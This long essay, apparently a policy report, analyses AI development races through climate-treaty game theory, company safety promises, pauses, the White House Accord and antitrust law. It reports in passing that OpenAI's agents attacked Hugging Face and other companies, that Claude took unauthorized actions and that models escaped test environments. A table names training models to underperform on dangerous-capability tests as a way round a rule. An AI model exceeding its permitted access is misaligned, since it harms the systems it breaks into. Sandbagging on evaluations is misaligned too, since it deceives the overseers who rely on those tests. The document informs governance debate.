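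### A few developers instead of billions of emitters

Billions of people emit carbon dioxide, but only a few companies train the most powerful AI models, most of them in the United States and China. Nordhaus's work shows why this difference could matter a great deal.

Suppose that each unit of restraint is worth 1 to every country, and that q units cost the country providing them q²/2. A country acting alone provides one unit, because a second would cost it more than it gains. Members of a group count the benefit to one another, so each provides as many units as the group has members. If a country leaves, it goes back to one unit and the remaining members cut back by one unit each. The table leaves out countries that never joined, since they behave the same way whether or not a member leaves.

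| Size of group | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

A country in a large group that agrees to cut emissions does better by leaving, because the others will still cut a lot without it. Nordhaus finds that only groups of two or three are stable in this model, no matter how many countries there are. If ten equal countries formed five pairs, their carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient one. But if only two countries could build dangerous AI, a stable group of two would include them both.

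A deal between two countries can also encourage others. In *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, Gosnell and Tavoni (2017) mention that the joint announcement on emissions by the United States and China is often read this way.

The small number of developers makes coordination easier, but the number may not stay small, since developers can move to countries with looser rules, which Blomquist and colleagues call "regulatory flight". A deal between two governments might also account only for their own losses. Small island states at least have a seat at the UN climate talks. Blomquist and colleagues worry that a few decision-makers could set the rules for AI safety while developing countries, which share the danger, have no say and get few of the benefits.

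### Gradual damage or a threshold

Each tenth of a degree of warming does a little more harm. Some harms from AI, such as spam and job losses, may also grow gradually, but a system might escape human control suddenly once it became capable enough. Climate change may have thresholds too, such as the point at which a large ice sheet starts to collapse, and economists have studied how such thresholds affect cooperation.

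In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 students played a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, every player lost about €15. Players could announce their plans but did not have to keep to them.

When players knew that their group needed to buy 150 chips to avoid the loss, 18 of 20 groups avoided it. When the number needed could be anywhere from 100 to 200, 16 of 20 groups bought so few chips that they were certain to suffer the loss, and the other four had at least an 80% chance of suffering it.

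The prices explain the difference. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the others buy 135 chips, a player can buy the last 15 for €6 and save €15, which makes the game a trust dilemma. If the threshold is uncertain, each chip above 100 reduces the chance of the loss by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the usual €0.05, but an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so the players are in a prisoner's dilemma.

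Barrett and Dannenberg then tested narrower ranges in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. No group avoided the loss when the range was 20 chips wide or more, but 40% of groups did when it was 10 chips wide. This again fits the prices, because an extra chip is worth €0.80 to its buyer when the range is 20 chips wide and €1.55 when it is 10.

In real life, uncertainty about the threshold might shrink as the danger approaches. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment on this, in which some groups received a warning halfway through a ten-round game. A warning that located the threshold to within 10% increased cooperation, though not reliably, while one that located it to within 30% did not increase it.

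A threshold therefore makes coordination easier if everyone knows roughly where it is, but nobody knows even roughly where the threshold for losing control of AI is. Tests for dangerous capabilities might serve as early warnings, but these experiments suggest that they would have to be very precise. Vague warnings can still help, since Hurlstone and colleagues cite research in which people did more to avoid an uncertain threshold than they did when there was no threshold.

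### Who suffers, how soon, and what the winner gets

Most people who profit from oil can expect to die before the worst warming arrives, but an AI catastrophe could kill the developers themselves. This should make coordination easier, as long as they believe it. Many already say they do, whereas for decades few people in the fossil fuel industry admitted there was a climate problem.

The shorter time has mixed effects. At a discount rate of 4% a year, $100 of harm a century from now counts as $2 today, while the same harm in five years counts as $82. People deciding about AI therefore have less reason to leave the problem to later generations. But diplomacy is slow. Governments held the first World Climate Conference in 1979 and did not adopt the Paris Agreement until 2015. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a climate campaigner, warns that people working on AI safety may have less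 time to learn from their mistakes. Overall, a short deadline probably makes coordination harder, because even governments that want a treaty need time to negotiate one.

Scientific disagreement also makes AI risk harder to address than climate change. Climate scientists agree on what causes warming, while AI experts still disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends learning from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which regularly reviews the evidence for governments, but a similar panel for AI could only summarise the evidence that exists.

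Experts also disagree about the remedy. *Is AI safety the new climate change?* quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He used to think the problem needed deep new insights, but now thinks developers could remove much of it by doing about 40 known things, none of which seems that hard. If he is right and Hinton's remark is out of date, AI is becoming more like climate change, in that politics is the main obstacle.

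The prize for being first is probably the most harmful difference. The first company or country to build AGI might gain a lasting advantage, whereas nobody gains one by emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide before anyone else. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that climate change starts as a prisoner's dilemma and becomes a trust dilemma as the damage mounts and countries meet repeatedly. It predicts that AGI will remain a prisoner's dilemma, because the prize doesn't shrink and there may be only one round.

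This contrast is overstated. Global emissions were still rising in 2025, more than three decades after governments signed the first climate treaty, so mounting damage doesn't reliably produce cooperation. The essay also accepts that the AGI race could become a trust dilemma if racing made developers likely to lose control of what they built. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar result in their models when the hazard is high enough.

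Climate policy also involves competition for a large prize, but the prize is for clean technology. In 1975 solar panels cost about 400 times what they cost in 2023. China now makes most of the world's panels and earns money by helping other countries emit less. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* doubts that safe AI will ever beat unsafe AI on price in the same way, but it expects safety measures to cost very little compared with the trillions of dollars needed to replace the world's energy system. That is true of tests and research, but a long delay could cost developers and their customers far more.

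### What climate agreements suggest

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions limits for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew. The Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own target, and the United States has left it twice. Nordhaus, in *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (Foreign Affairs, 2020), blamed the failings of both agreements on their reliance on voluntary arrangements, which encourage free-riding. Perlo's *After Paris* (2025) draws lessons from this record for the international AI summits.

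Barrett and Dannenberg's game had a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 chips. The students proposed on average that their group buy 166, promised to buy 158 between them, and bought 77. Countries have likewise promised smaller cuts than their common goal requires.

Nordhaus's solution is a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and put a tariff on imports from everyone else. By his calculations, a fairly low tariff would persuade most countries to join as long as the carbon price was no more than $50 a tonne. A club for AI could similarly deny outsiders something they want, such as advanced chips. But a tariff works because it costs a country more than the country saves by polluting. If a government believed that AGI would bring lasting military dominance, a modest trade penalty would not change its mind.

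### Ozone and nuclear safety

Trade penalties have already worked once, under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Countries phased out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, and members restricted trade in them with non-members. Barrett and Dannenberg note that once enough countries have joined such a treaty, each of the others does better by joining too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) credits the treaty's success to a clear scientific consensus, the availability of substitutes, and financial arrangements that addressed countries' concerns about fairness.

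AI resembles ozone depletion more than climate change in one important way, because a small number of companies made most of the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Blomquist and colleagues add that the ozone treaty needed the countries that bought the gases as well as those that produced them. But a fridge with a different coolant keeps food just as cold, whereas a company that wants AGI may not accept a safer but less capable system. American officials also expected cutting the gases to benefit the United States even if no other country cut them. Jones's estimates suggest that spending on AI safety research may also benefit a country that acts alone. Slowing AI development is less likely to do so, since a rival could carry on.

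Nuclear safety offers a different model, in which national rules come first. Blomquist and colleagues note that the American reforms after Three Mile Island later contributed to international standards. Aviation and food safety developed in much the same way. Governments could also start with national rules for AI without waiting for a treaty, and it would remain clear who was responsible for what. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites several papers on lessons from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

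A safe product doesn't have to be cheaper than a dangerous one if regulators can keep the dangerous one off the market, as nuclear plants show. But nuclear rules improved largely through accidents that humanity survived, and it might not survive the first AI catastrophe. After Chernobyl contaminated much of Europe in April 1986, for example, governments agreed by September on a convention requiring them to warn one another of nuclear accidents.

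## Do voluntary promises not to race hold?

AI companies have made voluntary promises, much as countries did in the Paris Agreement. OpenAI made the most demanding one in 2018, when it was still a nonprofit laboratory. In its charter, it worried that late AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". This is the merge-and-assist clause, which some critics call stop-and-assist.

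OpenAI left the details of its promise not to race to "case-by-case agreements", but suggested that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The promise therefore applies while AGI is still some way off. The news site gentic.news describes it as applying once a rival has achieved safe AGI, but the race would be nearly over by then. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build such systems safely.

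### Why the 2013 race model favours such a promise

Armstrong and colleagues recommended reducing enmity and encouraging teams to merge, and the clause could do both. Low enmity means that a company doesn't think losing is much worse than winning, which is true of a company that would rather help a careful rival than compete with it.

OpenAI's withdrawal would also let the leader take more care. When teams know one another's capabilities, the leader can be only as careful as its lead over the second team allows. With five teams, full enmity and μ = 1, that lead averages one sixth, and the risk of disaster is 83%. If the second team drops out, the leader only has to stay ahead of the third, so its average lead doubles to one third and the risk falls to 67%. Any help from the team that dropped out would increase the lead further.

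The leader gets this benefit only if it believes the promise. Otherwise it has to keep hurrying. The example also shows that one company's promise can do little while three others keep racing. In Polborn's model, the promise would do slight harm, because four competitors are a little more reckless than five.

### Who would decide that the time had come

OpenAI didn't define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious", and it didn't name anyone else to judge whether a rival qualified. In 2026 the obvious candidate is Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded. In *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) blames a deep schism between the two companies for a race towards ever more powerful models. A company that distrusts its rival can easily conclude that the rival isn't value-aligned, so the promise is easiest to escape when hostility is high, which is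 also when keeping it would do the most good.

The suggested trigger is also ambiguous. Suppose three equally strong labs are racing, with a 90% chance that at least one of them builds AGI within two years. Each has a 30% chance of being first, so if "success" means winning, no rival meets the trigger. If it means building AGI at all within two years, all three might meet it, and if they had all made the same promise, each would owe the others its help. The wording suits a race with one clear leader, but in the 2013 model the danger is greatest when the leading teams are close together.

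"Assisting" could mean anything from sharing safety research to handing over staff, computing power and model weights, and OpenAI has never published a plan for it. In the same charter, OpenAI argued that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence, which gave it a reason to go as fast as it could until the condition for assisting was met.

American antitrust law is another obstacle. A company may generally stop competing on its own, but section 1 of the Sherman Act was written to prevent rivals from agreeing to stop, and regulators could challenge an outright merger. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes how the subscribers who sued four AI companies in September built their case from executives' public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later,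 Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knowingly coordinated.

The lawsuit has not established that the companies broke the law, but it shows how a "case-by-case agreement" might look to a court. Even much smaller agreements are difficult. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that a deal for the two companies to probe each other's models collapsed after reaching the contract stage. Informal cooperation is easier. OpenAI's head of policy said that month that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*).

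### What survived OpenAI's restructuring

Until 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit controlled a commercial company whose operating agreement put the charter's principles above any obligation to make a profit, as *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* points out. In October 2025 OpenAI turned this company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for 20 concessions.

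The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the new company to publish the charter, which it describes as setting out the principles the company will use to carry out its mission (paragraph 4). A lawyer for Delaware called this one of the state's key concessions. Not For Private Gain, a group of critics of the restructuring, welcomed it in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) as a renewed commitment to merge and assist. But the group noted that the merge-and-assist clause would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't.

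The memorandum itself has legal force. A San Francisco court settles disputes about it, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. But the only thing it clearly requires is publication. A judge could easily order OpenAI to put a document back on its website, but would find it much harder to order OpenAI to help Anthropic.

An attorney general might have a stronger case under paragraph 8 of the memorandum, which requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security issues. Nobody has tested whether a decision to keep competing with a safer rival counts as such an issue. The memorandum also requires 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to change the company's formal mission, but it doesn't require notice of changes to the charter's principles.

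#### Had the trigger already been met?

In March 2026 critics argued that the conditions of OpenAI's promise to stop racing had been met. Their argument holds only if AGI is close, a rival is likely to build it first, and that rival is careful. OpenAI's leaders have given some support to the claim that AGI is close. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Altman later predicted that before 2027 OpenAI would be running a system in-house that he considered AGI.

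But this remark also gives OpenAI a way out, because a company that expects to build AGI itself can deny that anyone else is about to build it first. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reports that in April, when Anthropic was gaining ground and had just announced Mythos, OpenAI assured investors that its early spending on computing power gave it a key advantage. Investors are unlikely to put money into a company that says it may soon have to stop competing, so OpenAI's managers have a strong reason never to find that the trigger has been met.

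#### The principles of April 2026

*Our principles* (Altman, 26 April 2026) sets out five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The merge-and-assist clause is not among them. In the nearest equivalent, Altman expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This might involve a pause, but the statement specifies no trigger and doesn't commit OpenAI to stop competing. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) similarly found that the focus had moved from the long-term risks of AGI towards AI's present economic and social effects.

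However, OpenAI has not withdrawn the 2018 charter. The charter was still on its website in June 2026, with the clause intact, and Not For Private Gain found the same in September. Altman's principles don't mention the charter, so they neither replace nor reaffirm it. But in its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) wrote that "five core principles" guide its work, and these are the April principles. The clause is therefore still a published commitment, but OpenAI no longer includes it when describing how it makes decisions.

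Altman also promised in April to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". Leaving out the company's best-known promise without comment seems inconsistent with that pledge. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain in its first annual report on its mission whether it still accepts the clause and how it would carry it out.

There is a respectable argument for dropping the clause. The first of the new principles opposes concentrating power in a few hands, and combining two of the leading labs would do that. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". If OpenAI now thinks that merging would be more dangerous than racing, it could withdraw the clause openly and give that reason.

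### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Under the merge-and-assist clause, OpenAI would stop competing in response to a careful rival's progress. But the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release, lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI has to confirm that the danger has really changed, judge that the adjustment wouldn't add meaningfully to the overall risk, announce it publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

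Several companies could each meet that last condition and still do a lot of harm together. If one developer's unprotected model creates a 5% risk of a catastrophe, and four others then relax their safeguards and add half a percentage point each, the risk rises to about 7%. Each of the four could call its own contribution small. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits how far it can relax its safeguards. But the provision only permits OpenAI to relax them when others do, and doesn't oblige it to tighten them when others tighten theirs.

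In its Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, Google DeepMind also wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's promise changed more over time. In 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. In October 2024 it added a footnote saying it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

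Version 3, from February 2026, includes a commitment to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until Anthropic has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. But Anthropic can resume without such an argument once it has used up its lead over competitors. The leading team in the 2013 model does much the same at full enmity, when it uses its entire lead for safety and no more. So a company two months ahead would delay at most two months, and a company with no lead wouldn't delay.

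Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* describes the new policy as a decision to race rivals rather than delay risky AI. One can defend the change as honest, because a promise a company would certainly break under pressure gives outsiders false comfort. Tegmark's criticism is harder to answer. He argues that AI companies resisted regulation for years and so created the competition they now cite as an excuse. In his view, the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

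### Sharing the winnings

A company can also reduce enmity by promising to share the profits if it wins. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI developers would commit to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits.

Suppose two developers don't know who is ahead, and μ = 1. Each values winning at 100, losing at 20 and a disaster at 0, so enmity is 0.8 and the risk of disaster is 37.5%.

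| What the winner does | Value of winning | Value of losing | Enmity | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 100 | 20 | 0.8 | 37.5% |
| Gives 20 to charity | 80 | 20 | 0.75 | 33% |
| Gives 20 to the loser | 80 | 40 | 0.5 | 0% |

Pledging to give the winnings to charity makes winning less attractive, and pledging them to the loser also makes losing less painful. A pledge to benefit "humanity" falls between the two, depending on how much the rival's owners expect to share in the benefits or care about those who do.

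OpenAI made a pledge of this kind in 2019, when it set up its commercial company. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and reserved anything above the caps for the nonprofit. The 2025 restructuring abolished the caps. In exchange, the nonprofit received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The nonprofit would previously have received all profit above the caps. Its stake would now entitle it to $260 billion of each $1 trillion, plus whatever the warrant adds, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

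Not For Private Gain also worried in its 2025 statement that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed. This could affect decisions about safety as well as money, because the nonprofit's safety committee can halt releases. The caps probably cost investors little in 2019, when profits above them were a remote possibility. By the time OpenAI abolished the caps, it was worth $500 billion and investors had much more to gain from their removal.

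### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The run was due to begin in November and will now begin in January. Amodei's main reasons were to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. He wrote that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that the company would extend the delay if necessary.

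Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to other work, including alignment. Anthropic therefore gave up more than it would have by only changing the date.

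The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's delay of the run postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the run is on hold. As an experiment, Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Lifland estimates that applying this wait throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

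These figures measure lost time but leave out any gain in safety. If the six weeks kept a rival or a criminal from stealing the model's weights, they could be worth far more than three days. But Gan's model also suggests that one lab slowing down alone achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could also help settle the question, if they can see the original schedule and are allowed to publish what they find.

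*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, less than two weeks after the company went public. Investors may have valued the caution, or they may have agreed with Lifland that the delay would make little difference.

### Which promises lasted

Companies have kept some promises, and the clearest case also comes from OpenAI's restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) requires that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors not sit on the company's board. OpenAI appointed the second, Paul Christiano, on 9 September 2026, weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum, since nine of the eleven directors still serve on both boards. But OpenAI met the requirement, and anyone could check that it had.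 It had promised a specific number of directors by a specific date to officials who could take it to court.

A promise is also more likely to hold if someone inside the company has the power to apply it. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. Nobody at OpenAI has a comparable responsibility for deciding when the company should stop competing.

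Deadlines have been less effective when only OpenAI enforced them. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it would review the document at least once a year and specify safeguards for the most dangerous models before building one. Not For Private Gain found the framework unchanged after 17 months, although OpenAI had by then classified its Astra model as having critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI paused some of its training that summer and announced it would update the framework, but only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

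A pause is also easier to judge when the company states the conditions for ending it. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes an earlier pause in which Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return to product work. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but like OpenAI in 2018, he didn't say what evidence would be enough or who would assess it.

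The record of these promises doesn't prove that outside enforcement made the difference, because the promises that companies kept were also easy to keep. OpenAI can appoint a director with almost no sacrifice, but it could lose its business by assisting Anthropic. A promise not to race becomes hard to keep just when it applies, because AGI then seems close and the prize is largest.

Legal penalties could also make it expensive to break such a promise. California's SB 53 penalises large developers that don't follow their own published frameworks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of breaking this law by failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to.

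But companies that face penalties for breaking promises have a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain found that the new framework omits the Preparedness Framework's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities. A law that sets the minimum standard itself would remove this problem. In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted OpenAI's similar view that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules.

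## Can companies and governments agree on a common pace?

Most proposals for slowing AI now call for a common rule, either a speed limit or a safety standard, that binds every developer at once. In Gan's model of three racing labs, a joint promise to keep to the pace that is best for the group would not be enough, because each lab would gain by breaking it. Speeding up would improve that lab's own chance of winning the prize, while the others would share the added danger.

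### What an agreement needs

A common rule needs a limit that inspectors can measure, a good chance of catching anyone who exceeds it, a response that makes cheating unprofitable, and enough members.

People who want to slow AI disagree about what to limit. Lifland explains that the AI Futures Project favours a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei would rather block models that reach dangerous capabilities before their safeguards are ready. He also proposes a waiting period before a company may use a much better model to improve its next models.

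| What the rule limits | What inspectors would check | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for AI research | What the company's chips are doing | Relabel capability research as safety work |
| Research use of a new model during a waiting period | When the model was ready and who used it | Make many small improvements, none of which counts as a new model |
| Models with dangerous capabilities | Test results and safeguards | Train the model to do badly on the tests |
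| Size of a training run | How many chips ran, and for how long | Find a method that needs less computation |

A lab gains most from breaking an agreement on pace when every other lab complies. Gan points out that a rule that slows all labs equally leaves their relative positions unchanged, so a lab that secretly speeds up still improves its odds. With the model's baseline numbers, a lab that got six months ahead of two evenly matched rivals would raise its chance of winning the commercial prize from 33% to 44%.

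The less likely inspectors are to catch a violation, the larger the fine has to be to deter it. If breaking the limit is worth $20 billion to a company and inspectors have a 25% chance of noticing, the fine has to exceed $80 billion. If they have an 80% chance, it only has to exceed $25 billion. A fine is useless if the secret project causes a catastrophe first, so inspectors would also need the power to stop the work. As the formal models of pacing showed, quick detection also helps because rivals can respond before the violator has gained much.

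An agreement to slow down doesn't have to include every developer. A two-year slowdown can safely leave out a developer that is five years behind, but not one that is six months behind.

### What the companies' employees asked for

The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* came out a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into other companies. A first-day copy of the signatory list has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous, and the total soon passed 1,200. Nolan reports that the signatories included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment.

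The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and the statement proposes no limit, date or condition for using the tools. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. That probably helped persuade so many people from rival companies to sign, but it also means that their signatures don't show agreement on any particular rule.

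In a podcast interview after the break-ins, Altman went slightly further than the statement. According to Axios, he said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare for new capabilities.

The government could already restrict individual models. Nolan reports that in the two months before the statement, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These interventions followed few published rules. They also restricted who could use finished models, which doesn't necessarily slow research on the next ones.

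### Amodei's three steps

In September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow AI development (*We Must Pace the Frontier*). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a group of OpenAI's agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

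He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Current models show such behaviour, so researchers could make good use of extra time. He believes that even a year or two more before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

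- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
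- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluators would help detect cheating, but the September plan gave them no specific speed limit to check. Amodei proposed one in his November essay. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. He also wants the government to be able to block both public releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk.

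Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Even so, both delays are less than half of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. The rule would have to become much stricter, or be combined with other rules, to cause a delay that long.

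### The White House Accord

The agreement that companies have signed does not address the pace of AI development. On 29 September 2026, President Trump, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its opening principle, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

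The two-page text lists four layers of protection that each company training and deploying frontier models should have. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also keep models from hacking into other systems. An internal team makes sure those controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too. An independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

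Earlier incidents clearly prompted the clause about hacking. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed tests in which their models reached systems outside the test environment. Anthropic alone had reported four cases of unauthorised access.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The text says it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time, but it contains no penalties. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

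Outsiders will be able to check fairly easily whether a company has hired an auditor, but they may not learn what the auditor finds, because the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results.

Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. The audits could lead the labs to do more safety research, but the labs would then race faster, as they would if the government subsidised that research. In the model, raising the share of computing power that every lab uses for safety from 5% to 25% cuts the risk of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%.

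The faster race explains only part of this result. By Gan's formulas, the risk would be about 46% if the labs spent five times as much on safety but kept their old pace, so the speedup cancels roughly a quarter of the gain from the extra spending. Most of the remaining risk comes from the original speed. Under a common rule that sets the pace that is best for the labs as a group, the risk is 5.8% with the lower safety share and 4.1% with the higher one.

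Gan's model makes speed look far more important than safety spending because it assumes that safety knowledge accumulates mostly with time. Half of the baseline learning in the model requires no dedicated computing power. The model also doesn't measure how well audits work. An auditor who finds that a company's agents can escape their test environment might prevent a disaster that more research spending would not.

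### Why the companies can't simply agree

In early September 2026, the New York State Assembly (2026) posted a letter calling on all frontier labs to immediately establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". The labs would negotiate it together, and third parties would verify it. The signatories thought AI was moving faster than governments could, though they didn't see the framework as a substitute for government action. American companies that did what the letter asked might be breaking the law.

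Antitrust law exists because rivals who agree to compete less usually harm their customers. Courts condemn the clearest cases, such as fixing prices or limiting output, without asking whether the agreement did any good. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs harm to competition against benefits to it. A joint limit on how fast companies improve their products looks a lot like a limit on output, and the subscribers who sued four AI companies that month made much the same complaint.

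Good intentions are a weak defence under American antitrust law. In the 1970s, an American engineers' society forbade its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, holding that competitors cannot defend such a ban by claiming that competition itself is dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a very similar claim.

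Agreements on safety standards carry less antitrust risk than agreements on pace. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint research ventures and to the development of standards. The accord's regular meetings may still raise antitrust concerns, but its commitments cover safety controls, not the speed of development.

Customers might not lose from a slowdown. In Gan's baseline, racing labs leave 45% of their computing power for customers, while labs under the common rule leave about 95%. Under the rule, customers would get more use of existing models but wait longer for better ones. Gan's model doesn't include prices or demand, so we can't use it to compare what the two effects are worth to customers.

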